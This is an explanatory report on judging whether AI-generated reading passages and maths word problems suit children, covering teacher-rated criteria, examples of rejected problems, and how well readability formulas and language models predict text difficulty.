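# Judging whether AI-generated educational content is suitable for children

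## What makes a school text suitable, and why being correct is not enough

Teachers and education companies now use large language models to write reading passages, comprehension questions and maths word problems for children. These AI systems write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Somebody then has to decide whether the result is suitable for a child. A text can be free of errors and still be wrong for that child because it is too hard to read, needs maths the child has not learned, describes something absurd, or deals with a subject that does not belong in a classroom. Most of the detailed research on these failures covers English-language maths problems and reading passages for American school grades, so its numbers do not necessarily apply to other languages and school systems.

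The practice is already common. For *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text*, an August report for Education Week, Schwartz (2026) interviewed Julie Highsmith, a first-grade teacher in Florida who estimates that AI wrote 75 to 80% of the "decodables" her pupils read. Decodables are short passages built around the letter-sound patterns a class is learning. Highsmith's phonics programme comes with two per lesson, and she can generate as many more as she wants with a tool called Project Read. The company behind Project Read says at least 100,000 educators use it. Another company, MagicSchool, says its Text Rewriter, which adapts a text to a different reading level, had more than 180,000 users over the past year. Both figures count educators, so they don't show how many children read the texts or how often.

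Many people normally check whether a child will understand a text before a publisher releases it. The psycholinguist Maryellen MacDonald told Schwartz that a passage a teacher generates with AI will not get the same checks. Jean Gunderson, who teaches struggling readers in South Dakota, once got a comprehension question about a character's dislike of soccer, a game he never plays in the story. Gunderson caught the mistake, and she credits years of experience for her ability to sort through such material. She thinks newer teachers might find it harder.

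### How a model comes to write a school text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples gathered from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings when it makes mistakes. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it better at a particular job.

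A teacher instead writes a prompt, the instruction given to the model, and may include a few finished examples for it to follow. These examples steer only one reply, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's settings.

Christ, Kropko and Hartvigsen (2024), in *MATHWELL*, used both prompting and fine-tuning to build a generator of word problems for kindergarten to grade 8. Their prompt gave eight sample problems, then asked for a new grade-school problem on a given topic, along with a short computer program to work out the answer. The researchers drew up a list of 43 topics with teachers, from dinosaurs and pizza to Batman and Taylor Swift. For the fine-tuning, they trained Meta's Llama-2 model on existing maths problems, had it write 3,234 new ones and asked teachers to mark them. They then trained it again on the 1,906 that met every criterion.

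### Grades and standards

A grade is a US school year. Children are about 6 to 7 in grade 1 and 13 to 14 in grade 8, and "K-8" means kindergarten to grade 8. A standard is a goal for what a child should know and be able to do by the end of a grade. Many states share one set of standards, the Common Core. The Common Core State Standards' *About the Standards* page lists 41 states, the District of Columbia and four territories that have adopted it. Standards don't specify how to reach the goals. Achieve the Core's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the detailed plan for day-to-day teaching is the curriculum, which local communities and educators choose for themselves.

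Some standards define the task more precisely than others. *EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025) generates problems to match Virginia's standards rather than the Common Core because Virginia gives difficulty limits and number ranges for every standard, and the Common Core does not always do so. One Virginia grade 4 standard covers multiplying whole numbers of two digits by one digit, three digits by one, or two digits by two. 14 × 25 fits this standard, but 214 × 25 does not. If the standard said only "multiplication", a checker could not rule out 214 × 25.

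### The questions a text has to pass

In *MATHWELL*, Christ and colleagues judged each problem on three criteria: the problem had to be solvable, with one correct answer; the answer supplied with it had to be right; and the problem had to be appropriate, meaning that teachers would feel comfortable giving it to a K-8 pupil. Appropriateness is by far the broadest criterion, covering grammar, good sense, subject matter and the difficulty of the maths. *EDUMATH*, also by Christ and colleagues, kept all three criteria, narrowed the range to grades 3 to 5, and added standards alignment, which means that solving the problem has to involve the maths set out in the chosen standard. *EDUMATH* counted a problem that was too hard as misaligned, whereas *MATHWELL* had counted it as inappropriate. Both studies measured reading level separately, by formula.

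Pulled apart, these criteria come to six questions. Most of them apply to reading passages too.

| Question | A maths problem fails if | A reading passage fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Can the child solve it? | a necessary number is missing, or two facts conflict | a comprehension question concerns something that is not in the story |
| Is it right? | the answer is wrong, or the working is too muddled to follow | it contains a false statement |
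| Can the child read it? | hard wording hides a sum the child could do | words or sentences are beyond the child |
| Is the difficulty right? | it needs maths the class has not reached, or no maths at all | it depends on letter patterns or background knowledge the child lacks |
| Is the subject fit for a classroom? | it involves, for example, hurting people | the same |
| Does it make sense? | the situation is impossible or silly | the language is stilted or confusing |

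Correctness covers only the top two rows and depends on the numbers and facts. Reading level depends on the words, difficulty on what the class has learned so far, and fitness on what adults think children should encounter at school. A text can change in one of these respects without changing in the others, so passing one check is poor evidence that it will pass another.

A text can be easy to read and still be unsuitable for young children. The Common Core State Standards' *Appendix A* reports that several common readability formulas place *The Grapes of Wrath* at grades 2 to 3, when children are about 7 to 9. The formulas measure little beyond vocabulary and sentence structure, and Steinbeck used familiar words and simple sentences, and wrote much of the book as dialogue. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *Protocol for Measuring Text Complexity* uses the novel in its worked example.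 It starts from the same low score, then adds a human reader's notes that the book has several levels of meaning, sophisticated themes and characters who speak in dialect, and that the story is easier to follow for someone who knows about the Great Depression. It recommends the novel for grades 9 to 10.

The Common Core State Standards give equal weight to three kinds of evidence on how hard a text is. Software measures the text, an attentive reader assesses its meaning and structure, and a teacher considers the particular pupil and the task.

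### Problems that teachers turned down

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 human-written grade-school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to train and test models. In one problem, a man called Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the nine cost $1.50 each, and the other five cost $5.50 more each. A day's pills therefore cost 4 × $1.50 + 5 × $7.00 = $41, and the whole course costs $574. The problem has one answer and uses ordinary arithmetic, but Christ and colleagues mark it as inappropriate for young learners because it is about taking pills. If Henry bought stickers instead, the working would be the same and the objection would no longer apply.

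Models wrote the rest of the rejected problems here. In one, by Llama-2, a cat has 100 kittens, of which 20 are calico, 30 are tabby and the remainder Siamese. The answer is 50, the subtraction is easy and the content is inoffensive, but the problem doesn't make sense. Christ and colleagues object that no cat could give birth to 100 kittens, or to kittens of different breeds. (The breed objection is weaker, since calico and tabby are coat patterns, but the 100 is enough.) They also rejected a problem asking how many legs a soccer team of 32 has, because that is a strange thing to want to know. A longer problem rejected in *EDUMATH* has the same fault. Of 25 permission slips for a field trip, 7 are in, and the problem divides the remaining 18 among 13 pupils and asks what fraction of a slip each one must return. A child can do the division, but pupils don't return fractions of a permission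 slip.

Another kitten problem, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, has the opposite fault. Mrs. Johnson owns 12 cats with three kittens each. The kittens grow up and have two kittens each, and the problem asks how many kittens there are now. The right answer is 72, but the model's solution also counts the first 36, which are adults by then, and gets 108. A teacher who checked only the tone and subject could easily approve it.

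A problem can use easy words and still be too difficult for a child. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote one in which the Pokémon character Pikachu has a 60% chance of winning each round of a battle, and the child must find the probability that he wins all five. The answer is 0.6⁵, or just under 8%. A seven-year-old fan could read most of the problem, but Christ and colleagues say it requires the probability of independent events, which pupils typically meet in high school or in a first statistics course at college.

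A problem can also be unsuitable because it is too easy. The fine-tuned MATHWELL model generated a problem about a field hockey team with 3 forwards, 3 midfielders, 3 defenders and 2 goalies, where the child has to say how many forwards there are. The question states the answer, so the child practises finding a number in a sentence and does no maths. Christ and colleagues gave the same reason for rejecting a problem about the tennis player Serena Williams, who will double her wins for the season if she wins 8 more matches. That rejection is debatable, because a child still has to see that doubling a number means adding the same number again, which would be a decent puzzle for some pupils.

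Whether a problem's difficulty is right may depend entirely on the standard it is meant to teach. In one problem, a school has 24 boxes of 15 books and arranges the books in displays of 8. The 360 books fill 45 displays. The problem is correct, sensible and harmless, but it failed in *EDUMATH* because the model had been working from the grade 4 multiplication standard and the problem also needs division. It might do very well in a week on division.

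Even solvability and accuracy, which seem mechanical to check, depend on the reader. In one problem, the Ninja Turtles order eight pizzas of eight slices each, every Turtle eats two slices, and the pupil has to work out how many are left. Anyone who knows that there are four Turtles gets 56, but Christ and colleagues called the problem unsolvable because it never gives the number of Turtles, and not every child knows it. *EDUMATH* also has a solution for sharing 378 pencils among 14 classrooms that ends with the correct remainder, zero, but repeatedly redoes the division. Christ and colleagues counted it as inaccurate because they required working that a pupil or teacher could read.

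The two studies disagree on how much each kind of failure matters. *MATHWELL* treats problems that are too difficult or have unsuitable content as harmful to young learners, and problems that are strange, contain typing errors or give away the answer as bad but not harmful. *EDUMATH* treats a failure on any of its four criteria as equally harmful, because any of them makes the problem unfit to hand out. The stricter rule suits someone deciding whether to use a single worksheet. *MATHWELL*'s ranking is more informative for comparing two tools that fail equally often, because a teacher would rather get a strange problem than an unsuitable one.

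### Batman and the Power Rangers

The examples give the least guidance on whether a problem's subject is suitable. LLEMMA, a model specialised in maths, wrote a problem about how many "baddies" Batman knocks out with 60 punches if each punch knocks out seven. The answer is 420. Christ and colleagues found the problem comical but rejected it because it involves physically harming another person.

Yet they present a problem about the Power Rangers, a team of television superheroes, as a good example. The Rangers defeat 15 evil monsters on Monday, twice as many on Tuesday and 10 fewer on Wednesday than on Tuesday, for a total of 65.

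Both are sums about superheroes winning fights. In one, the opponents are monsters rather than people, and "defeated" leaves the method to the imagination, while the other is all about the punch. The objection can't be to Batman himself, since teachers helped put him on the list of topics. But a stricter teacher could reject both problems and a more relaxed one could pass both, and neither would be misreading the criteria. The instructions for *EDUMATH* give language about harming someone as an example of unsuitable material, so whoever applies them must decide whether a monster counts as someone. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is subjective, and their own teachers often disagreed about it. A list of banned words would not settle the matter either, because a list that caught "punch" and "pills" could also reject a perfectly good problem about mixing fruit punch for a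 party.

### Why correctness is easier to automate

Correctness can be checked against an answer, and developers use this in training. In what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts maths or coding tasks and gets a reward when its result is right. Once the answers are in place, no person has to look at each attempt. Models have improved quickly on such tasks, and by 2025 the best systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of human gold medallists, far beyond anything in a K-8 classroom.

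A newly written word problem has no answer key, so checking it takes more work. Each *MATHWELL* problem comes with a program that a computer runs, which guards against arithmetic slips but not against calculating the wrong thing. In one problem, a shelter feeds 40 dogs two cups of food each per day for 30 days from 40-cup bags. The program rounds up even though the division is exact, and gives 61 bags instead of 60. Still, anyone who reworks the problem will find the extra bag, and everyone will agree that it is a mistake.

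Nothing comparable exists for the Batman problem, which can be judged only by asking qualified people what they think of it. Developers can also train a model on opinions, by rewarding the outputs that people prefer, but someone has to supply those opinions, and for school texts it should be someone who knows the age group. The teachers and other annotators for *MATHWELL* spent 96 hours reading just over 5,000 problems.

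A second difficulty is the text that models learn from. A model predicts what is likely to come next based on the writing it has seen, most of which is by adults for adults. The evidence for this is indirect. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train models on the sort of language a child might encounter. The organisers assembled a collection for it, with about 40% from sources intended or appropriate for children, such as children's books, speech to children and simplified English. They note that standard training collections consist mostly of text that was written to be read and may have been edited.

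In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025), researchers compared picture stories by German children with stories that models wrote from the same images. The models produced complex sentences and had difficulty matching the children's context-rich language. The researchers attributed this partly to a lack of children's writing in the training data. Writing like a child is a different skill from writing for one, so this result is only loosely relevant to school texts. The software around a model may not adjust for age either. Memari and Ruggles (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education*, reviewed 258 studies and found that most AI tutoring systems give children in kindergarten to grade 2 the same interface as children in grades 3 to 5.

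A model can still write for a seven-year-old, and simpler writing is more likely if the prompt names the grade or includes eight suitable examples. But nothing makes the model write this way by default, and a teacher who asks only for "a story about volcanoes" hasn't said who will read it.

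## Measuring reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula

A readability formula gives a rough estimate of a story's reading level in a few seconds, using features that a computer can count. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the best known in schools, uses only the number of words, sentences and syllables. The result is a US grade, so a score near 4 suggests a text for grade 4. Its designers created the formula about fifty years ago with adults in mind.

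### A formula for adult readers

Rudolf Flesch was an Austrian lawyer who fled the Nazis in 1938 and took a doctorate at Columbia University in New York. According to Oxford University Press' *Reading, writing and readability* (2019), his 1943 dissertation contained a formula for predicting the difficulty of adult reading material. It counted names and personal pronouns, which make a text easier, and prefixes and suffixes, which make it harder. A simpler version, by Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, needed only sentence length and word length:

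Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The formula subtracts points for long sentences and long words, so a higher score means an easier text. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch argued that long sentences take more work because readers must hold the ideas in suspense until the full stop, and that long words tend to have more parts to make sense of. For example, "unmistakably" has two prefixes and two suffixes, while "take" has none. In his samples, comics scored 92, *Reader's Digest* 65 and the *Harvard Law Review* 32. Flesch also matched scores to school levels, with 90–100 for grade 5 and 0–30 for college graduates. His table starts at grade 5, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a text suits grade 1 or grade 4.

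The US Navy also wanted grades, because its enlisted personnel read at about a ninth- or tenth-grade level on average and its training manuals were harder than that. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) recalculated Flesch's formula for these readers in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. They took 18 passages, averaging 170 words, from manuals on subjects such as fog, rope and when to salute. Then they tested 531 personnel, most of them recent high-school graduates. Each person took a standard reading test, which gave a reading grade, and then filled in the gaps in nine of the passages, where every fifth word was missing. A passage counted as ninth-grade, for example, if half of the readers at that level got at least 35% of the gaps right.

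Kincaid and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which a formula best fits the data. It gave them the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readers in this experiment ranged from grade 6 to grade 16 (the end of college), and the easiest passage came out at grade 5.5. A score of 2 is therefore well below any reader or text that Kincaid and colleagues tested. They noticed that Flesch's conversion table followed a slightly different slope at grade 7 and below, but this didn't concern them much because the Navy had little material that easy. In a K-8 school, nearly all the material is at those levels. They also wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, and some of their own results were further off. For example, a passage about rope came out at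 grade 16.1 in the test and 11.8 by the formula. Only tests with children can show how well the scores predict children's reading.

### Working out a score

Adding one word to the average sentence raises the grade by 0.39, so going from 10-word to 15-word sentences adds about two grades. One extra syllable in every ten words adds 1.2 grades. Subtracting 15.59 only shifts the result onto the scale of school grades. For example, a text with ten-word sentences and only one-syllable words scores 0.1 instead of 15.7.

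The GSM8K problem about Henry's pills is short enough to score by hand. It opens with "Henry took 9 pills a day for 14 days", which is nine words. The sentence about prices has 17 words and the question has 10, which makes 36 words in three sentences, or 12 words per sentence. Apart from the numerals, every word has one syllable except "Henry", "other" and "total", which have two each. If each numeral also counts as one syllable, the total is 39, or 1.083 syllables per word:

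0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 1.083 − 15.59 = 4.68 + 12.78 − 15.59 = 1.87

That would suit a child in grade 1 or 2. But a person reading the problem aloud says "fourteen", which has two syllables, and "one dollar fifty" and "five dollars fifty", which have five each. This adds nine syllables, for a total of 48, or 1.333 per word:

0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 1.333 − 15.59 = 4.68 + 15.73 − 15.59 = 4.82

The score has gone up by almost three grades, although the text is the same. Someone who reads the prices as "one dollar and fifty cents" and "five dollars and fifty cents" gets 52 syllables and a score of 6.1.

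Flesch told his readers to count a numeral as a one-syllable word. Kincaid and colleagues also counted a numeral as one word, but gave it the syllables it has when spoken, so 1918 has four. The grade-level formula is theirs, so 4.8 is the more faithful score. The choice hardly matters for a story with few numerals, but it matters more for maths problems, which contain many.

Neither score reflects whether the subject is suitable for children. The formula treats "pills", "grapes" and "knives" alike because each has one syllable. Replacing pills with stickers would raise the lower score from 1.9 to 3.5, because "stickers" has two syllables and would appear five times. The formula would therefore rate the version fit for a classroom as harder to read.

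### Why calculators disagree

Most evaluators count syllables with a calculator, whose programmer has decided how to treat numerals. A program can also miscount sentences. If it treated the decimal points in $1.50 and $5.50 as full stops, it would count five sentences in the pills problem, and the lower score of 1.9 would fall to 0.0.

Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, ran ten web pages of health information through eight calculators. The largest difference between calculators using the same formula on the same text was 12.9 grades, for the Automated Readability Index, which counts characters instead of syllables. Flesch-Kincaid scores varied nearly as much. For an unedited page on diabetes risk factors, they ranged from grade 9.9 to 20.4, while the score calculated by hand was 11.9.

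The scores were much closer together once the researchers had removed incomplete sentences and any full stops in mid-sentence. The diabetes page then scored between 11.0 and 12.2, and the largest gap between Flesch-Kincaid scores on any page was 2.1 grades. However, for half of the pages, this cleaning removed more than a fifth of the text. Microsoft Word was the only calculator whose Flesch-Kincaid scores agreed well with the hand calculations. The calculators should disagree less about an ordinary story, which has fewer headings and lists than a health page, but a worksheet could easily cause the same problems.

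Using one calculator for every text makes comparisons fairer. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* takes this approach, treating the scores as dependent on the tool but the differences between models as meaningful. How the calculator handles numerals will still distort the comparison if one set of maths problems contains more prices than another. An evaluator who publishes scores should therefore name the software and explain how it counts. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* (2026) does this well. It gives the version of each program, explains that the syllable counts come from a hyphenation dictionary, and counts each list item as at least one sentence.

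### Scores below zero and very short texts

The lowest possible Flesch-Kincaid score is −3.4, for a text like "Go. See. Stop." in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word. Dr. Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham*, which averages 5.7 words per sentence and 1.02 syllables per word, also scores below zero, at −1.3. Any text with only one-syllable words scores below zero if its sentences average fewer than about ten words, and many books for beginners come close to meeting both conditions.

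Flesch-Kincaid scores can be negative, and a negative score doesn't correspond to any school grade. In *MATHWELL*, Christ and colleagues take such a score to mean that a text is easy to read because its words and sentences are short. It would be unwise to infer more than that, since a score of −2 doesn't mean that a text suits a younger child than a score of −1 does. For children who are just learning to read, it is more useful to check whether a passage keeps to the letter patterns they know.

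A tiny change can also move the score of a very short text a long way. "John loves Mary", which Flesch used as an example of very easy English, has a grade level of 1.3, but "John loves Sue" scores −2.6. One syllable changes the score by 3.9 grades in a three-word text, by a third of a grade in the pills problem, and by less than a tenth of a grade in a 170-word Navy passage. Sentence breaks matter even more in a text as short as the pills problem, where joining two of the three sentences would add 2.3 grades.

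Flesch's 1948 method avoided this by using three 100-word passages, according to a table of readability formulas from the University of North Carolina. Most maths problems are far shorter. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI-written captions for works of art, calls Flesch's reading-ease score coarse for texts of two or three sentences, so it uses the score to compare models, not to assign grades. A teacher could get a steadier score by treating ten problems on a worksheet as one text, but nine easy problems might hide a very hard one.

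### Choosing a cut-off

In *MATHWELL*, Christ and colleagues treat problems that score above 8 as inappropriate for a K-8 generator. If the score is accurate, such problems are too hard for even the oldest pupils to read. The limit is generous, since GSM8K problems average 4.24 and most would pass easily. A problem that scores 7.5 would also pass, though it would be too hard for a typical seven-year-old to read.

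A teacher choosing texts for one class needs an upper limit near that class's grade. The limit could reasonably be lower for maths because, as Christ and colleagues point out, hard wording is known to harm pupils' performance, especially if they are already struggling. Reading lessons also need a minimum level, since a grade 6 class won't get much practice from a grade 2 passage.

If the formula is accurate to within a grade at best and calculators can differ by two more, there is little reason for a limit of grade 4 to admit a text at 3.9 and exclude one at 4.1. It makes more sense to have a person read anything within about a grade of the limit. *Classroom AI* (2026), which uses models as teachers for particular grades, sorts scores into six broad levels: lower, middle and high elementary, middle school, high school and adult. It does this mainly because each formula converts scores to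 grades differently, but broad levels also make the result look less precise than a decimal does. A few syllables can still decide which level a text near a boundary falls into.

### Measures that count other things

The Flesch-Kincaid formula rates "grandmother" as harder than "silt", though most young children know "grandmother" and few know "silt". The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* quotes a US health agency's warning that formulas can't show whether readers know the words or whether the sentences are clear and cohesive. This is true of formulas based on length, but some other measures account for familiarity or cohesion.

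| Measure | What it uses to judge words | What it uses to judge sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | syllables per word | words per sentence |
| Automated Readability Index | characters per word | words per sentence |
| SMOG | words of three or more syllables | no separate measure, but the count covers 30 sentences |
| Dale-Chall | words missing from a list of familiar ones | words per sentence |
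| Lexile | how common the words are | sentence length |
| Coh-Metrix | word frequency, among other features | sentence structure and the links between sentences |

The Automated Readability Index is a good choice when a text is full of numerals or unusual names, because nobody has to decide how to pronounce them. Repeated hand counts also agree more closely. Kincaid and colleagues cite a study in which the index's test-retest reliability, a measure of this agreement, was 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for Flesch's reading ease. However, the index has two versions, which can give different scores. The pills problem, which has 132 characters including punctuation, scores 1.8 on the original version and −0.2 on the one recalculated for the Navy.

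Dale-Chall is better when vocabulary is the main concern, as in a science passage. Its list has about 3,000 words that American fourth-graders could reliably understand, and every other word counts as difficult. The list dates from 1995, so it omits newer words that children use every day, such as "smartphone". For younger children, an evaluator could use the Spache formula, which works similarly and suits texts up to about grade 4. Its revised version is 0.121 × (words per sentence) + 0.082 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.659. Because nothing is subtracted, the score is never negative.

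SMOG, short for "Simple Measure of Gobbledygook", estimates the schooling a reader needs to understand a text completely. In its simplest form, it takes the square root of the number of long words in 30 sentences and adds 3. It tends to give higher grades than Flesch-Kincaid. The diabetes page, which had a hand-calculated Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.9, scored 14.1 with SMOG. SMOG is therefore a cautious choice for texts that readers must not misunderstand, such as a letter to parents about allergies. It is a poor choice for the early grades because it can't go below 3. It is also a poor choice for short maths problems. Scaled up to 30 sentences, the pills problem scores 3 if each numeral counts as one syllable and about 7.5 if numerals are counted as spoken.

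Lexile is mainly useful to a school that already has Lexile scores for its pupils or library books, because the school can then place a new text on the same scale. According to UNC, the Lexile formula is proprietary, so a teacher can't check a score by hand.

Coh-Metrix is software that measures many features of a text, including cohesion, or how well its sentences connect. It is worth using on a longer passage that someone has simplified by splitting its sentences. "The farmers moved uphill because the river had flooded" has a Flesch-Kincaid score of 6.3. "The river flooded. The farmers moved uphill" scores 4.3, but the child now has to work out why the farmers moved. Coh-Metrix is less useful for a three-sentence maths problem because there is very little text to measure.

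An evaluator can also combine several measures. In *EDUMATH*, Christ and colleagues used eight, including all of those in the table except Lexile. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for harder texts, and took the average. The teacher-approved problems from *MATHWELL* have an average Flesch-Kincaid score of 2.50, well below GSM8K's 4.24, but on the combined scale the averages are 0.358 and 0.371, a tiny gap given how much individual problems vary. Combining measures makes a comparison less dependent on any one formula, but a teacher can't read the combined score as a school grade.

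## How far a reading-level score can be trusted

A reading-level score predicts how hard readers will find a text. Researchers have tested these predictions by tracking people's eyes as they read, quizzing them afterwards, and asking teachers which of two texts a student would find easier. The eye-tracking and quiz experiments involved only adults, so the evidence most relevant to classrooms comes from teachers' judgements and the grades publishers assign to school material.

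### Reading speed and comprehension

Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested 20 ways of scoring a text's readability. They recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, reading paragraphs from Guardian news articles. Language teachers had rewritten all 162 paragraphs in simpler English. Each person read 54 paragraphs, half in the original version and half in the simpler one. People reading an easier text should look at each word for less time, skip more words and look back less often.

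The researchers compared the change in each paragraph's score with the change in how people read it. If a formula works, the paragraphs whose scores fall the most should also gain the most in reading ease. The rewriting cut reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers, or roughly one second and three seconds over a 97-word paragraph.

Scores from Flesch-Kincaid, five other traditional formulas and six language models, including GPT-5, mostly correlated weakly with these gains, and many of the correlations were too weak to distinguish from chance. Lexile, which many American schools use, did especially badly. Word length and word frequency did better, and the best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. A language model supplies the probability of each word, and every halving of that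 probability adds one to the surprisal. A word with a 1 in 2 chance of coming next scores 1, and a word with a 1 in 8 chance scores 3.

The gains were small and eye movements vary a lot between people, so even an excellent measure might not have predicted them very well. But surprisal and word length did better than most of the formulas despite the same variation.

Most of the formulas did better when the researchers compared different paragraphs than when they compared two versions of the same paragraph, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on the topic. A formula is therefore more useful for choosing between an article about pets and one about tax than for checking whether a rewrite made an article easier.

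Surprisal can't simply replace the formulas, because it doesn't give a grade and may fail on books for beginners. Thieffry and Martinc (2026) note in *Assessing Readability with LLMs* that simplified text with a restricted vocabulary can be less predictable to a language model than advanced academic prose, because it is so unlike the writing the model was trained on. Many decodables are simplified in this way.

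Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension*, had 487 adults read or listen to health information, rate its difficulty, answer four questions and write down what they remembered. Formula scores correlated with how hard the written texts felt (0.33 for SMOG), but not with how many questions people got right or how much they remembered. Four questions, two of them true-or-false, measure comprehension imprecisely, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect. Still, the results don't support the idea that people understand more of a text with a lower score.

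Children might give different results from adults. An adult recognises most words at a glance, while a six-year-old may have to sound them out, so a long word could slow the child down much more. Gruteke Klein and colleagues therefore call for eye-tracking data from children, since many readability tools are meant for them.

### What teachers and other adults think

Some of the most relevant evidence for schools comes from CLEAR, a collection of about 4,700 excerpts suitable for grades 3 to 12. In *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability*, Crossley, Heintz and colleagues (2022) showed teachers pairs of these excerpts and asked which one a student would find easier to understand. The 1,116 teachers whose answers they kept made more than 111,000 comparisons. The researchers used these to calculate a difficulty score for each excerpt, much as a chess league can rate players from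 the results of their games.

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 common measures with six based on language models, using 1,000 of these excerpts and four other English collections. It reports Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that depends on how many pairs of texts a measure puts in the right order. Without ties, a tau of 0 means that half the pairs are in the right order, 0.4 means 70%, and 1 means all of them.

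On CLEAR, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level had a tau of 0.36, and the best model judge had 0.59. On science texts for grades 1 to 12, the figures were 0.40 and 0.61. The formula is clearly better than chance, but it puts many pairs of texts in the wrong order. Counting the difficult words in a text did slightly better than the formula, with a tau of 0.40 on CLEAR and 0.48 on the science texts.

Belem and colleagues also looked at why people had judged 90 explanations to be at elementary, high-school or graduate level. Vocabulary was the most common reason. People who chose the elementary level often mentioned helpful examples or analogies, and those who chose a higher level often mentioned when students learn about the subject, neither of which Flesch-Kincaid takes into account.

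Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers for a general audience. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, against 0.37 for Dale-Chall and 0.56 for the best language model. Readers gave one summary, about acute respiratory distress syndrome, an average of 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, yet most of the formulas placed it at college level or higher. The summary helps readers by explaining that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease, but the long words in its name still raise the score. Similarly, the word "photosynthesis" raises the score of a children's passage each time it appears, even if the passage explains it well.

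Measuring more features of a text doesn't necessarily make a reading-level score more reliable. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) compared eight readability formulas and 1,066 other features with people's ratings of simplified English. For single sentences, none had a correlation above 0.22 with the ratings of simplicity.

Human judgements are an imperfect standard too. A teacher who picks the easier of two excerpts is predicting what a student will find difficult, and can be wrong. A model whose scores match teachers' judgements may reproduce their mistakes.

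### Asking a language model instead

Most researchers still measure readability with formulas. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, found 337 papers from 2025 that used formulas and only nine that used language models. They tested ten freely available models on 14 datasets in six languages. They compared the results with human ratings or, for three datasets, with labels showing which of two texts was simpler.

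Simply asking a model for a score was, on average, no better than using a formula. The models Grossman and Chen selected averaged 0.595 across the 14 datasets, against 0.599 for the formulas, and the models scored higher on only six. This comparison slightly favours the formulas, because Grossman and Chen picked the best formula for each dataset afterwards. The model scored much higher on CLEAR, at 0.725 against 0.517, so a teacher with English texts for these grades has more reason to try a model than the overall average suggests.

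Grossman and Chen got better results with two changes to the method. They included the rating scale's definitions in the prompt when the human raters had used a scale with definitions. They also calculated the score from the probability the model gave each level, instead of using only the model's answer. For example, if a model gives level 3 a probability of 10%, level 4 60% and level 5 30%, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2.

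Finally, they combined this score with a formula's. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 9, and the rating set the weight of each score. At a rating of 7, the model's score counted for 70% and the formula's for 30%. The combined score averaged 0.74 and beat the formulas on all 14 datasets. But it only ranks a text against others in the same batch, so a teacher can't use it to decide whether the text suits grade 3 or grade 4.

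Thieffry and Martinc asked models to choose the exact level. Their best set-up used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, which was given one example from each level and reasoned before answering. The table shows how well it ranked the texts in four collections, compared with Flesch-Kincaid and average sentence length alone. A figure of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| Texts | Flesch-Kincaid | Sentence length alone | Model |
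|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela, US grades 2 to 12 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| OneStopEnglish, three levels for learners of English | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| WeeBit, ages 7 to 16 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Slovene textbooks, grades 1 to 13 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The formulas did very well on Newsela because its editors rewrite the same article for several grades, and shortening the sentences is one of their main changes. A formula that measures sentence length can detect this editing whether or not it helps children. The WeeBit results are probably a better guide to ordinary school texts, and the model outperformed the formulas there.

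The model could put texts in a sensible order, but it was much worse at choosing their exact level. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts only exact matches, it scored 0.15 on Newsela and 0.32 on WeeBit, which has just five levels.

The model's answers were also unstable. Thieffry and Martinc ran this set-up twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and text-length settings. Although they had turned off randomness in the model's replies, 23% of its answers changed. Flesch-Kincaid gives a text the same score every time, as long as the software stays the same.

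### When two measures disagree

The two sets of maths problems from the last section show how much can depend on the choice of measure. EGSM, the set of teacher-approved problems from *MATHWELL*, scores 2.50 on Flesch-Kincaid, against 4.24 for GSM8K. The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the individual problems vary). Christ and colleagues suggested in *MATHWELL* that EGSM may therefore be more appropriate for children who struggle to read.

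On the eight-measure scale that Christ and colleagues used in *EDUMATH*, EGSM's advantage shrinks to less than 0.1 standard deviations (0.358 against 0.371).

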